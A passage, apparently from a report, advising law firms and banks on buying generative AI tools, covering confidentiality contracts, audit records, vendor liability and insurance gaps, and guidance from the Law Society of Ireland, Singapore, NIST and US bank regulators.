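A product can pass every accuracy test and still be unsuitable for confidential work. The Law Society of Ireland's *Evaluating AI Vendors* recommends that law firms get a contract that keeps client data out of model training, specifies where the vendor processes the data, and lets the firm retrieve and delete it. The Law Society also stresses the difference between consumer and enterprise versions of the same product. That difference is contractual and has little to do with specialization, so a buyer should compare the specialized product with the general model's enterprise version, at the enterprise price.

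A firm that keeps an audit record of each question, answer, source and model version can find out which tool made a mistake and which other work may be affected. In *Lacey*, it was hard to tell which tool had made the mistake.

Standard software contracts often exclude or limit the vendor's liability for inaccurate output, as the Law Society of Ireland warns. Insurance may not cover the loss either. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, probably from a low base. Buyers should ask why a vendor that advertises near-perfect accuracy accepts no liability for errors.

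### What official and professional guidance covers

Much of the guidance for buyers covers contracts and security, and little of it explains how to measure accuracy. The Law Society of Ireland's assessment has 34 criteria, each worth up to 5 points, and recommends buying at 80% or more. The criteria include whether a solicitor can verify the output and who is liable for errors, but none requires a test of how often the product is wrong. A vendor could also score the minimum on all four confidentiality criteria and still finish with 154 points out of 170, or 91%, by getting full marks elsewhere. The Law Society's separate list of warning signs partly guards against this, but a buyer would be safer treating confidentiality as a requirement, whatever the total score.

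The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector*, published in March 2026, gives more attention to accuracy. It recommends that firms define an acceptable level of accuracy for each use, compare test results with that level, and have users try the product before full adoption. The parts on choosing and introducing tools don't explain how to build the test, so a firm could combine the guide with IMDA's guidelines. Canadian firms can also use the worksheet in the Canadian Association of Law Libraries' *AI in Legal Research and Writing Applications*.

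In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft US guidance, written mainly for technical staff but also meant to inform purchasing decisions. The draft recommends reporting confidence intervals and not overgeneralizing from scores, according to ExecutiveGov. Even without running a test, a buyer can ask a vendor for confidence intervals and for claims that go no further than the scores support.

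Banks have less official help with generative AI. In April 2026, US regulators revised their guidance on model risk in the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, but excluded generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the guidance does cover how banks should validate other models they buy from vendors. A bank choosing between Rogo and Claude will have to decide for itself how much testing is enough.
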